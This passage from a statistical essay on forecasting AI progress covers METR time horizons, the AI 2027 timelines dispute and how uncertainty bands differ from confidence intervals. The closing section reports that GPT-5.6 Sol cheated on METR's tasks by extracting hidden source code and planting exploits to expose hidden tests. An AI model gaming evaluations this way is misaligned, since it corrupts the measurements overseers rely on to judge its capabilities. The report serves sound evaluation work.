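with $\phi$ the density of $u$ and $\gamma$ taken as the same for all tasks. The two definitions agree at 50%, because easy and hard tasks then cancel out. At 80% the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the first definition gave about 110 minutes and the second about 5. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

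Moss originally described METR's method as using the first definition. METR's staff replied that it is closer to the second, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, and the spread in difficulty flattens that curve. Moss withdrew the description but thought METR's figure matched neither definition. Meanwhile, a statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model that also used the second definition, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. He guessed that Moss's spread includes errors in the task lengths that METR had only estimated.

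Two careful models of nearly the same data give 80% horizons on either side of METR's estimate, and one differs from it by a factor of eight for Opus 4.5. The effect on dates is smaller. Switching definitions moves Moss's mean date for an 80% horizon of one month by 20 months under the linear shape and 11 months under the quadratic.

### The argument over the AI 2027 curve

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* forecast when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's trend and gave 45% of its weight to faster-than-exponential growth. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

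The disputed curve makes each doubling of the horizon 10% easier than the last. Write $T_1$ for the length of the first doubling and $q$ for the ratio of each doubling to the one before. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$T_1\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

and if $q$ is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only $T_1/(1-q)$. The model's median $T_1$ was 4.5 months. In the next table, twenty doublings take an 80% horizon from 15 minutes, roughly where it stood in early 2025, to about 130 working years. The figures leave out any speed-up from automated research, which the full model adds.

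| $q$ | Twenty doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 months | never |
| 0.95 | 58 months | 90 months |
| 0.92 | 46 months | 56 months |
| 0.9 | 40 months | 45 months |
| 0.85 | 29 months | 30 months |

The original model set $q$ at 0.9 in every faster-than-exponential run, so its band did not include uncertainty about $q$, which determines the curve's shape. Titotal also showed how little the data restrict that shape by fitting two three-parameter curves to METR's horizons. Both matched past horizons closely, but by 2030 one had reached infinity while the other was at a few months. AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on its own blog.

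#### A starting horizon that makes no difference

The formula for the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not include the present horizon. Titotal objected that an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one with a 15-minute horizon. AI Futures Project replied that the doubling time applies to a particular level of capability, so a model that starts from a lower horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, such that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

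With $q$ at 0.9, starting from one millisecond would make the first doubling take about 36 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 30 years rather than 45 months. This answers the objection as far as the equation is concerned. It also means that a simulation must not draw the starting horizon and the first doubling time independently, since a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time.

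#### Where the case for the curve comes from

AI Futures Project bases its case for a bend in the METR trend on two arguments rather than on the trend's apparent speed-up, which it considers weak evidence. The first argument, which METR researchers also make, is that a capable enough AI would have an infinite horizon. The second is that very long tasks mostly draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

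Neither argument establishes where the bend begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, which the reply describes as possible but unlikely. Lifland checked the curve against his intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be, then calculating the $q$ those estimates implied. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks implied a $q$ of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. He did not really believe $q$ was constant, but he kept it constant because he could find no better curve that was equally simple, and chose a median of 0.92 for the group's next model. That model's distribution for $q$ covers uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink, but not his view that they shrink faster at longer horizons.

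#### What the authors changed

The largest correction fixed a bug and moved the median date nine months later. The model multiplies the pace of research by a factor that grows from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway through, the code used the geometric mean of those numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the factor above 1, which gives $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} = 1.87$. When titotal ran the original code backwards in time, the factor fell below 1, which would imply that past AI tools had slowed research down.

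Together, the corrections prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson and a few of the authors' own moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project conceded that the curve in a widely shared chart of the *AI 2027* trend had not come from its model and contained a separate bug.

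The paper still defends the faster-than-exponential shape, and now says 45% was too little weight for it. After the bug fix, that shape matched the past horizons well when run backwards, and better than the exponential did. The paper attributes the good match to luck, since it had not been checked before publication.

The technical dispute between Titotal and AI Futures Project reflects a disagreement about what a model needs before anyone acts on it. Titotal wants strong conceptual reasons for the model or a record of successful prediction, and sees neither. AI Futures Project answers that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That may be true of the median, but it is a weaker defence of the uncertainty band, because a reader who takes a narrow band at face value may be worse off than one who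 knows the forecast is a guess.

### Testing the 2025 trend on later AIs

The trend that Kwa and colleagues published in 2025 can now be checked against a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current suite. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon should have grown to about 3.2 hours by then. The confidence interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a range of 2.7 to 4.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

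The fastest extrapolation is therefore below the lower limit of the measurement. METR had changed its task suite and fitting software in the meantime, and its audit produced several lower estimates for Opus 4.6. The last column below gives the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that each estimate would imply, if that model's 60-minute time horizon is right.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Implied doubling time |
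|---|---|---|
| Published | 12 h | 97 days |
| Same steepness for all AIs | 8.4 h | 113 days |
| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks and SIMEX | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

Every row gives a doubling time shorter than 166 days, so the forecast still fails under the revised methods. A large error in the starting point could change that. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was two hours and Opus 4.6's was five, the doubling time was 262 days. But that requires two large errors in opposite directions, and the two AIs faced many of the same tasks, which tends to push their errors in the same direction.

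Claude Opus 4.5 had given a less clear result three months earlier. The trend's forecast was about 2.5 hours. METR's estimate on the original suite was almost twice that, but its wide interval easily included the forecast.

The numerical extrapolation band in Kwa and colleagues' paper puts the arrival of AI with a one-month (167-hour) horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2030, although the introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon and growth returned to 207 days per doubling, AI would reach 167 hours around April 2028, slightly before the band begins. Starting from 7 hours 38 minutes, it would get there in August 2028, inside the band. The date falls within the band only if growth returns to this slower trend, and even then only if one accepts the lower starting estimate. METR could not observe the crossing with its present suite, because the longest tasks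 take about 30 hours.

METR's later estimate of the average doubling time since 2019, 196.5 days, is well inside the earlier confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The assumption that the next year would resemble that average was wrong, however. Kwa and colleagues left the faster 2024–2025 trend out of the main band, although they had noticed that o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain.

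This test gives useful information about the trend's speed but almost none about its shape. If the time horizon starts at 60 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, then after 346 days an exponential gives 5.8 hours and a curve with a $q$ of 0.9 gives 6.8. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 contains both. AI Futures Project made the same point about earlier results that its members had cited in support of their forecast, saying that those results were mostly evidence of faster doubling, not of a bend. Two years after the start, the same two curves would be at 40 and 150 hours, which METR could tell apart if it had long enough tasks.

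### Weighting and averaging the shapes

The simplest way to deal with several plausible shapes is to publish a separate result for each, as Moss did. Readers can see how much the answer depends on the shape, and nobody has to assign weights. But people who need one probability will choose one of the results or average them in their heads.

One can also let the data set the weights, for instance by making them proportional to the exponential of each predictive score:

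$$w_k = \frac{e^{\text{ELPD}_k}}{\sum_m e^{\text{ELPD}_m}}$$

With this formula, a gap of 6 points gives one shape 400 times the weight of another, and a gap of 3 gives 20 times. These are extreme weights for shapes that Moss considers equally good. The formula ignores noise in the scores, and a different set of tasks might reverse their order. More careful versions resample the scores, or choose the weights that make the combined forecast predict best. Both usually give less lopsided weights, but the weights still depend on how well left-out task results are predicted, which is weak evidence about growth after 2026.

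#### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of shape as one more unknown. For a forecast date $t^*$ and shapes $M_1, M_2, \dots$, with $D$ for the data:

$$p(t^* \mid D) = \sum_k p(t^* \mid M_k, D)\,p(M_k \mid D), \qquad p(M_k \mid D) \propto p(M_k)\int p(D \mid \theta, M_k)\,p(\theta \mid M_k)\,d\theta$$

The integral is the average probability that a shape gives to the data over its prior, where $\theta$ now stands for all the shape's parameters. This averaging penalises needless flexibility, but it also makes the weights more sensitive to priors than the forecasts within each shape are. Suppose the data determine a quadratic's curvature precisely, and the modeller widens the curvature's flat prior tenfold. The quadratic's forecast hardly changes, but its weight relative to the other shapes falls by a factor of ten.

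When the data provide little evidence about the shape of the curve, the weights stay close to the modeller's initial choices. Moss describes someone who believes in faster-than-exponential growth and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. The mean date for reaching an 80% horizon of 125 years on randomly picked tasks is then about April 2031. Giving the straight line an equal share moves the mean date to around the middle of 2032. Adding the saturating curve leaves no finite mean.

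Averaging the forecasts from two model shapes can also put the median at a date that is unlikely under either. If we weight the linear and quadratic forecasts for a 50% horizon of 125 years equally, and treat each interval as log-normal in time from the end of 2025, the combined 95% band runs from about September 2028 to July 2033, with a median around September 2031. The chance that AI reaches that horizon before the median date is 94% under the quadratic forecast but only 6% under the linear one.

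The band's upper limit is also sensitive to the weights. If the saturating curve receives more than about 2.5% of the weight, the 95% band has no finite upper limit.

#### Shapes that nobody included

For any event $S$, such as "no AI reaches a one-month horizon before 2035", the averaged probability is

$$P(S) = \sum_k w_k P_k(S) \;\le\; \max_k P_k(S)$$

because a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. If each shape on the list gives the event a 1% chance, no choice of weights can give it more. Suppose progress stalls at 20 hours for three years and then resumes at its old pace. None of the four curves can bend that way. An average of them gives some probability to the resulting dates only where one of the curves reaches the same date by another route.

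More data will not correct for a shape missing from the list. As data accumulate, the weights tend to concentrate on whichever listed shape comes closest, and the average becomes more confident even if that shape is wrong. The 2024 kink is a real example of a missing shape, since all four of Moss's curves are smooth. A forecaster can add a kinked curve now because the kink is visible, but the next kink may come after the forecast.

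Some forecasters may prefer to reserve part of the probability for "none of these". The reserved part gives no dates, but it limits how much confidence they can claim. If someone reserves 20% and the listed shapes put 95% of their probability inside a band, the band's overall probability is at least $0.8 \times 95\% = 76\%$ and at most $76\% + 20\% = 96\%$. The 20% is a judgement that can't be estimated from the fit.

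### A discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed another remedy, which is to include the model's error as an unknown function. Applied to the horizon trend, it would look like this:

$$\log_2 \hat h_i = a + b\,t_i + \delta(t_i) + e_i$$

The discrepancy $\delta(t)$ is the amount by which the true trend departs from the straight line at date $t$, and $e_i$ is ordinary scatter. The modeller gives $\delta$ a prior over smooth functions, typically a Gaussian process, which specifies how large the departures tend to be and how quickly they change. This prior covers trend shapes that averaging over a few listed equations leaves out.

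In the earlier example, with a 12-hour start and a doubling time of 131 days, the crossing date had a standard deviation of 85 days. Suppose the discrepancy at the crossing date is independent of the other errors and has a standard deviation of one doubling, or 131 days. The total standard deviation is then $\sqrt{85^2 + 131^2} = 156$ days. If the discrepancy's standard deviation is two doublings, the total is 275 days.

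It is hard to choose how large $\delta$ should be. Within the data, a steeper line with a falling $\delta$ fits as well as a shallower line with a rising one, so how much of the trend is attributed to each depends on the prior. Beyond the data, only the prior constrains $\delta$, so the width of the band depends on what the modeller assumed. Past misses offer some guidance. Opus 4.6 was 1.9 doublings above the 207-day trend after less than a year, which suggests that a discrepancy of two doublings is not excessive. But this is a single miss, and part of it may be measurement error.

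Engineers who use this method can often run new experiments near the conditions they want to predict. Forecasters can't measure next year's AIs, so they use the discrepancy term mostly to state their own judgement of how wrong the model might be.

### Slower growth in compute as a scenario

A forecaster may also doubt that past growth in compute will continue. Training compute for the most impressive language models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, according to Kwa and colleagues, doubling every 6 to 10 months. They were unsure whether the world has the capacity for many more such increases within five years. They expected limits on compute to slow the horizon trend somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the loss, but did not include this slowdown in the band.

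How much a slowdown in compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it does rely on compute, because researchers need compute for experiments. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the horizon's growth rate. If half of the trend would instead continue regardless of compute, the horizon's growth rate would fall by only a quarter. The table shows the time to a one-month horizon in the 12-hour example under both assumptions.

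| Growth in compute | Horizon growth proportional to compute | Half of horizon growth independent of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 498 days | 498 days |
| Halves after one year | 631 days | 542 days |
| Halves immediately | 996 days | 664 days |

The original 95% band for this example was 345 to 680 days, so only an immediate halving under the proportional view falls outside it. A slowdown delays distant thresholds much more. The 125-year horizon is 5.1 years away if compute growth is unchanged, but 9.3 years away if compute growth halves after one year and horizon growth slows in proportion.

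The rows of the table are scenario assumptions, and the columns are two views about the form of the model. A forecaster can run the whole simulation once for each row and label the results, leaving readers to judge how likely a slowdown is. She could also assign probabilities to the rows and combine the results, but she would have to base those probabilities on evidence about investment, chips and electricity, which METR's horizons don't provide.

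The forecaster's choice of column also limits which other models she can use. In the feedback law with $r$ above 1, software progress accelerates even if compute stays fixed, whereas under the proportional view, horizon growth stops when compute stops growing. If she draws $r$ from a distribution that extends above 1 and also slows the horizon trend in proportion to compute, she is using two incompatible forms in the same run.

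## How a conditional band differs from a confidence interval

Forecasters often call the middle 95% of their simulated results a "95% confidence interval". Whether that term is correct depends on what quantity the range describes, what the calculation treats as random, and what the 95% is a percentage of.

| Kind of range | What it is about | What is random | What 95% is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
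| Confidence interval | A fixed, unknown quantity | The data, so the limits vary between samples | Repeated samples whose interval contains the quantity |
| Credible interval | An unknown quantity | The quantity itself, as an expression of belief | Posterior probability |
| Prediction interval | A future observation | The data and the future observation | Repetitions in which the observation falls inside |
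| Conditional band | The output of a model | The draws of the model's inputs | Runs that end inside |

A 95% conditional band contains the middle 95% of a model's runs by construction, even if the inputs are absurd. A 95% confidence interval is meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but the actual share, called its coverage, may not be 95%.

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes confidence intervals from prediction intervals in the same way, but notes that some textbooks call both "confidence intervals". Li and colleagues explain in a caption that their predictive band is not a confidence band, because the explosion date in their model is itself random.

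### When a band is also a confidence interval

Suppose METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, does have 95% coverage. In the earlier example, an AI with a 12-hour horizon needs 3.8 doublings to reach 167 hours, which takes 407 to 612 days. If the starting horizon is exact and the trend continues, the true wait is 3.8 times the true doubling time. The 407-to-612-day range then contains the true wait exactly when METR's interval contains the true doubling time, so it also has 95% coverage.

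The same holds for any model output $f(\theta)$ that rises steadily with a single parameter $\theta$. If $L$ and $U$ are the limits of a confidence interval for $\theta$, then

$$P\big(f(L) \le f(\theta) \le f(U)\big) = P(L \le \theta \le U)$$

If the output falls as $\theta$ rises, the upper and lower limits swap. A simulation gives the same limits, because the model keeps the draws in order, so the middle 95% of doubling times produce the middle 95% of dates. The conditional band is therefore also a confidence interval for the date, as accurate as the bootstrap behind it, provided the model is true.

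Forecasters often fit a trend to logarithms. Chatfield notes that converting the limits of an interval back to ordinary units doesn't change its coverage. But if the error in the logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of one doubling, the converted central forecast is the median horizon, and the mean is 27% higher.

### Judged and combined inputs

Forethought's range for $r$, 0.4 to 3.6, comes largely from judgement. If a modeller would publish the same range whatever the next dataset contained, its coverage is 100% if the true $r$ is inside the range and 0% if it is outside, never 90% or 95%. The same is true of a band calculated from that range.

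A band that combines several inputs can have poor coverage even if each input has a valid confidence interval. Suppose the slower of two kinds of progress determines the speed of a takeoff, as in Tadepalli's model, and a modeller has independent estimates of the two growth rates with normal errors. She repeatedly draws both rates from normal distributions around their estimates, keeps the smaller rate each time, and reports the middle 95% of the rates she kept. If the two true rates are equal, her band contains the true minimum in only 88% of repeated studies. With five kinds of progress and equal true rates, it does so in only 31%.

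When the band misses the true value, it almost always falls below it. The minimum picks out whichever rate the data happened to underestimate, and the noise in the random draws then lowers the minimum further. The problem fades if one rate is clearly the slowest. With flat priors, the same bands are also correct 95% credible intervals, because a credible interval needs the right coverage only on average over the prior, not at every set of true values.

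### The threshold at r = 1

The feedback law's range for the blow-up date, "5.9 months to never", has the same coverage as the interval for $r$ from which it was computed, because a higher $r$ always gives an earlier date.

The coverage no longer holds if the modeller drops the runs that never blow up. The middle 90% of the remaining dates spans 5.4 months to about 15 years. If the true $r$ is 0.95, the right answer is "never", which no finite range can contain.

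The share of draws above 1 is a probability that $r$ exceeds 1 only if the modeller treats the draws as a posterior and accepts the prior that this implies. Suppose a study estimates $\log r$ with normal errors and a bootstrap reproduces those errors correctly. If the true $r$ is exactly 1, the share of bootstrap draws above 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100%, so about one such study in four would report a share of 74% or more by chance.

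### Future noise in a simple regression

Suppose a forecaster has the time horizons of 15 AIs released at even intervals over 36 months. She fits a straight line to their base-2 logarithms, and the AIs scatter around it with an estimated standard deviation $s$ of 0.7 doublings. She wants a forecast for month 60, two years after the last release. The variance of the fitted line at date $t$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{line}) = s^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}\right]$$

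The first term in the brackets comes from uncertainty about the line's level and the second from uncertainty about its slope. The average release date is month 18, so $t - \bar t$ is 42 months, and the sum in the denominator is 1,851. The brackets contain $0.07 + 0.95 = 1.02$, nearly all of it from the slope, so the standard error is 0.71 doublings. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.16 instead of the usual 1.96 because she estimated the scatter from only 15 points. Her confidence interval for the line is therefore ±1.53 doublings, or a factor of 2.9 each way.

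A new AI released in month 60 will not sit exactly on the line. Its own scatter adds one more term:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{new AI}) = s^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}\right]$$

The 95% prediction interval is ±2.15 doublings, a factor of 4.4 each way. If the fitted line reaches 100 hours in month 60, the confidence interval for the line is 35 to 290 hours, and the prediction interval for the new AI is 23 to 440 hours.

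A simulation that draws only an intercept and a slope gives roughly the first range. To get the second, the modeller must also add a random error to each run. The distribution of that error matters more for the second range than for the first. *USING STATISTICS*, a set of teaching notes, explains that with enough data, the interval for a line is fairly robust to non-normal errors because the estimate averages over many of them. A prediction interval depends directly on how far a single observation can stray. If AI companies occasionally release something far above the trend, ±2.15 doublings will be too narrow, even if the line is right.

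#### A change of slope

Neither formula allows for a trend that changes after the data end. Suppose the doubling time was six months throughout the data and falls to four immediately afterwards. By month 60, the new trend is two doublings above the old one. The table shows how often each interval would then contain its target if the forecaster had data on 15 AIs over the 36 months, and if they had data on 60.

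| | 15 AIs | 60 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the line | ±1.53 doublings | ±0.74 doublings |
| Prediction interval for a new AI | ±2.15 doublings | ±1.59 doublings |
| Coverage for the line after the change | 26% | under 0.1% |
| Coverage for a new AI after the change | 54% | 30% |

More data make both intervals narrower and more likely to miss. If the trend had not changed, all four intervals would have had 95% coverage.

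Ideally, a prediction interval would also account for uncertainty about the model's form, as *Five different sources of error* (2016) points out, but the usual time-series methods cover only the random variation in individual observations. The regression formula above does slightly better because it also covers uncertainty in the parameters.

These intervals can leave out much more uncertainty than they include. Chatfield recounts an exercise by the statistician David Draper with ten econometric models of the oil price, all based on data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty within the selected model. An interval that included the rest would have been about 2.2 times as wide.

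Meade and Islam compared three ways to calculate prediction intervals for growth curves and found that the bootstrap intervals were "far too narrow".

### One date or the whole curve

The intervals so far are pointwise, meaning that each has the stated coverage at a single date. A band made from 95% intervals generally has less than a 95% chance of containing the whole future path, although a reader may reasonably expect it to have that coverage. Chatfield describes a company that makes a separate 95% prediction interval for each month's sales in the coming year. If the errors were independent, there would be a 46% chance that sales fell outside the interval in at least one month.

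Suppose four companies each release an AI in month 60 of the regression example. Each AI has a 5% chance of landing outside the prediction interval, but the chance that at least one does is about 15%. That chance would be somewhat higher if errors in a trend forecast were not partly shared. Forecasting the best AI of that month requires an interval for the highest of the four.

A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the entire curve in a stated share of repeated samples. For a straight line, the standard version is the Working–Hotelling band, which uses the confidence interval's formula with a larger multiplier. With 15 points, the multiplier rises from 2.16 to 2.76, and the band at month 60 widens from ±1.53 to ±1.95 doublings. The ordinary pointwise band contains the whole line in only 86% of repeated samples.

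The pointwise band is still the right one for the crossing date of a single threshold. Fieller's interval uses this band and has correct coverage because the line has to be inside the band only at the true crossing date. A forecaster who wants the date ranges for the one-day, one-week and one-month thresholds to all be right together should use the simultaneous band.

### Testing coverage

A modeller can test a method's coverage on simulated data, where she knows the true values. She chooses a slope and a scatter, simulates 15 AIs, calculates an interval, and checks whether it contains the value she chose. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the coverage to within about 0.4 percentage points. In the regression example, the test would show coverage of 95% with the correct multiplier of 2.16 and about 93% with 1.96.

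The test can reveal a bad formula or a bootstrap that barely refits. It can't show whether real progress follows a straight line, because the modeller built a straight line into every simulated history. A more demanding test would also simulate bends and changes of slope, though the modeller would still have to decide which ones to include.

Real AI progress has happened only once, so we can't rerun it to see how often a band would contain the outcome. The extrapolation of METR's 2025 trend missed Claude Opus 4.6, which is evidence against that forecast but doesn't give a coverage rate. Even a record of 20 independent 95% bands would leave a lot of doubt. If the bands had their stated coverage, we should expect one miss. If the true coverage were only 80%, we should expect four, but there would still be a 21% chance of two or fewer.

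A single history can provide more tests if we forecast from several past dates, using only the data available at each. Chatfield describes how Williams and Goodman did this in 1971 with monthly data on business telephone lines. They fitted a model to the first part of the data, forecast the rest, added one more month to the first part, and repeated. They then built intervals from their forecast errors, with promising results. With a dozen or so frontier AIs, this method yields only a few two-year forecasts, and they overlap so much that one unusual year could make the errors unusually large or small in all of them.

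Tests on other kinds of data suggest that prediction intervals are usually too narrow. According to Chatfield, more than 5% of future observations typically fall outside 95% intervals. When he and a colleague fitted a set of neural networks to airline data, the errors were typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% intervals based on the smaller errors would contain only about 67% of new values.

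### How forecasters use the words

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AIs will exceed the training-compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. It estimates that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 AIs will have been trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act. The paper calls this range a "90% confidence interval" in some places and a "prediction interval" in others. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 1,000 simulated runs.

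"Prediction interval" is the better of the two names because the range is for a future count, and the simulation picks individual AIs at random as well as varying the parameters. But its coverage depends on inputs that Kumar and Manning partly chose by judgement. Annual growth in AI computing is 6.3 times in one source and 3.4 times in another. They give the second source three times the weight of the first, a choice they describe as subjective, and get a median of 4.1. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate of 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above the median, so practically no run uses it. With equal weights, the range for 2028 becomes 115 to 363.

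Another input is the largest AI's share of all the computing used for training in a year. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that they often have only six data points for such inputs. Past shares ranged from about 10% to 46%. They draw future shares from 5% to 50% and favour low values because they expect more companies to train frontier AIs. Making every share in that range equally likely would have lowered the median forecast from 165 AIs to 137.

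The database behind the forecast includes only notable AIs, so it misses many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning say their range does not cover this error, but suggest that using the whole range gives some protection. This protection could be limited, because their sensitivity test shifts more computing to smaller AIs as a possible correction, and the stronger version of this shift gives a median of 359, above the original upper limit of 306.

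To check the model, they ran it for 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside its 90% ranges. They consider this strong evidence that the forecast ranges will hold up, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years they were checking. Many of the same AIs also appear in several of the 24 counts, and four of the counts were zeros that the model had predicted exactly.

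Scoring the real forecast will be difficult too. By around mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed AIs above $10^{25}$ operations and 22 more that it thought were below that threshold but might be above it. The true count could have been from 33 to 55, while the forecast range for the end of that year was 32 to 64. Many companies don't disclose how much computing they use, and Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

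Epoch AI projects about 30 AIs above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 for the end of 2026. This agreement adds little support for the range, because both projections extend trends in Epoch AI's data and would share any error in it.

#### Conditional and unconditional bootstraps

Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, use "conditional" in a narrower sense. Their model concerns AI's effect on inequality, not AI progress, but their method resembles the simulations above. They set five parameters so that the model matches six published statistics. Then they add random errors to the statistics and refit the model, repeating both steps 1,000 times. The output is the change in the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1.

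The "conditional" version fixes a sixth parameter, which determines how much of a firm's profits its workers receive through higher wages, at 0.20. The "unconditional" version draws this parameter too, from a uniform distribution between 0.07 and 0.25. The 95% range for the change in the Gini coefficient is −0.015 to +0.026 in the conditional version and −0.015 to +0.024 in the unconditional version.

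Drawing another uncertain parameter slightly narrowed the range instead of widening it. One of the six statistics the model has to match is the change in the Gini coefficient itself, so each refit adjusts the other parameters to bring the output back towards that target. Chen and Meng explain that uncertainty about the target already dominates the range. When they vary the wage parameter over the same interval without refitting, the output moves from −0.012 to +0.015, which changes the sign of AI's effect on inequality.

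Even the "unconditional" range is a conditional band in the sense used here, because every run uses the same equations and the same values for three other parameters, including labour's share of production and the share of tasks that AI can assist with.

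## How to report a conditional band

Someone who reads that a takeoff will last "one to six years, with 90% probability" can't tell which equations the modeller used, which inputs she guessed or how many runs she left out. A good report gives readers enough to decide whether they accept the conditions behind the band, and roughly how to adjust it if they don't. It should include:

1. The type of interval, and what its percentage is a share of. A plain sentence works better than a label. One of METR's authors explained the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 by saying that METR's code would return a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes in 2.5% of resamples.
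2. The source of every input, whether data, judgement or assumption. Without this, readers can't tell what the width measures.
3. Which inputs the modeller linked and which she drew independently. Publishing the draws themselves shows the links.
4. Everything that stays the same in every run. A reader who expects a chip shortage needs to know that the model has none.
5. The share of runs in which the event never happens. Without this share, readers can't interpret the median date.
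6. Quantiles instead of means wherever a few runs can dominate the average, with "never" counted as the latest date.
7. A separate result for each form of the model, before any averaging, because readers may not share the modeller's weights.
8. The inputs that change the answer most, along with the ranges that the ranking depends on.
9. The code. Titotal's backward run of the *AI 2027* code revealed a problem that nobody could have noticed from the published dates.

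### Labelling the inputs

An extra column in a table is enough to show where the inputs come from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long the United States and China could keep to an agreement to pause frontier AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up or pull ahead more and more quickly. Gan's table of inputs has a column headed "Calibration status". Four of its entries are:

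| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Scenario target from AI Futures Project |
| Growth in compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Yield of safety research | 0.086116 a month | Fitted to a target |
| Share of the follower's early progress that comes from the leader | 81.49% | Implied by the model, not directly measured |

The word "fitted" can mislead readers here, because it usually means that someone chose a value to match data. Here the target is a 40% chance of catastrophe under regulation, which AI Futures Project judged for a worked example. Gan acknowledges this in the notes and describes the numbers as a scenario. Nothing in the table is an estimate from data, and the fitted value rests on a judgement even though it is given to five significant figures.

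In Gan's main example, both countries would have reason to cooperate through month 18.9 of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, that would extend to month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they would have no reason to cooperate even at the start. Gan gives these alternatives alongside the main result, so readers can see that the decimal place reflects only the precision of the arithmetic. Readers can also change the inputs on a web page that runs the model. A status column doesn't give a range for any input, though, so a modeller who wants a band still has to choose those ranges.

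*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses different columns for each input to its model of AI research: the existing estimates, their main weakness and the data that would improve them. For the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, the entry for existing data is "No data available". Unlike a status label, this format shows readers what evidence could change the answer and who could supply it, in this case mostly the AI companies.

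### Three horizons for one AI

A single number can also hide a choice about how to score the data. METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

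METR could count those attempts as failures, count them as successes or throw them out, and it published a horizon for each choice. The last column below extends each horizon to a working month (167 hours) at 131 days per doubling, METR's estimate for the trend since 2023.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 509 days |
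| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 162 days |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Already passed |

The standard rule's interval doesn't reach 71 or 270 hours, because every bootstrap round uses the same rule. Anyone who saw only the first row would think METR knew the horizon to within a factor of about four. The choice of rule moves the date by more than 500 days, whereas the 95% band in the earlier 12-hour example was 335 days wide.

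Averaging the rows wouldn't help, because each handles the cheating differently. The first counts every task on which the AI cheated as one it can't do, although it might have done some of them honestly. The last credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

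METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research, citing other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. METR disclosed that OpenAI had supplied those scores and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. It understood the approval as a check for confidential material and said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

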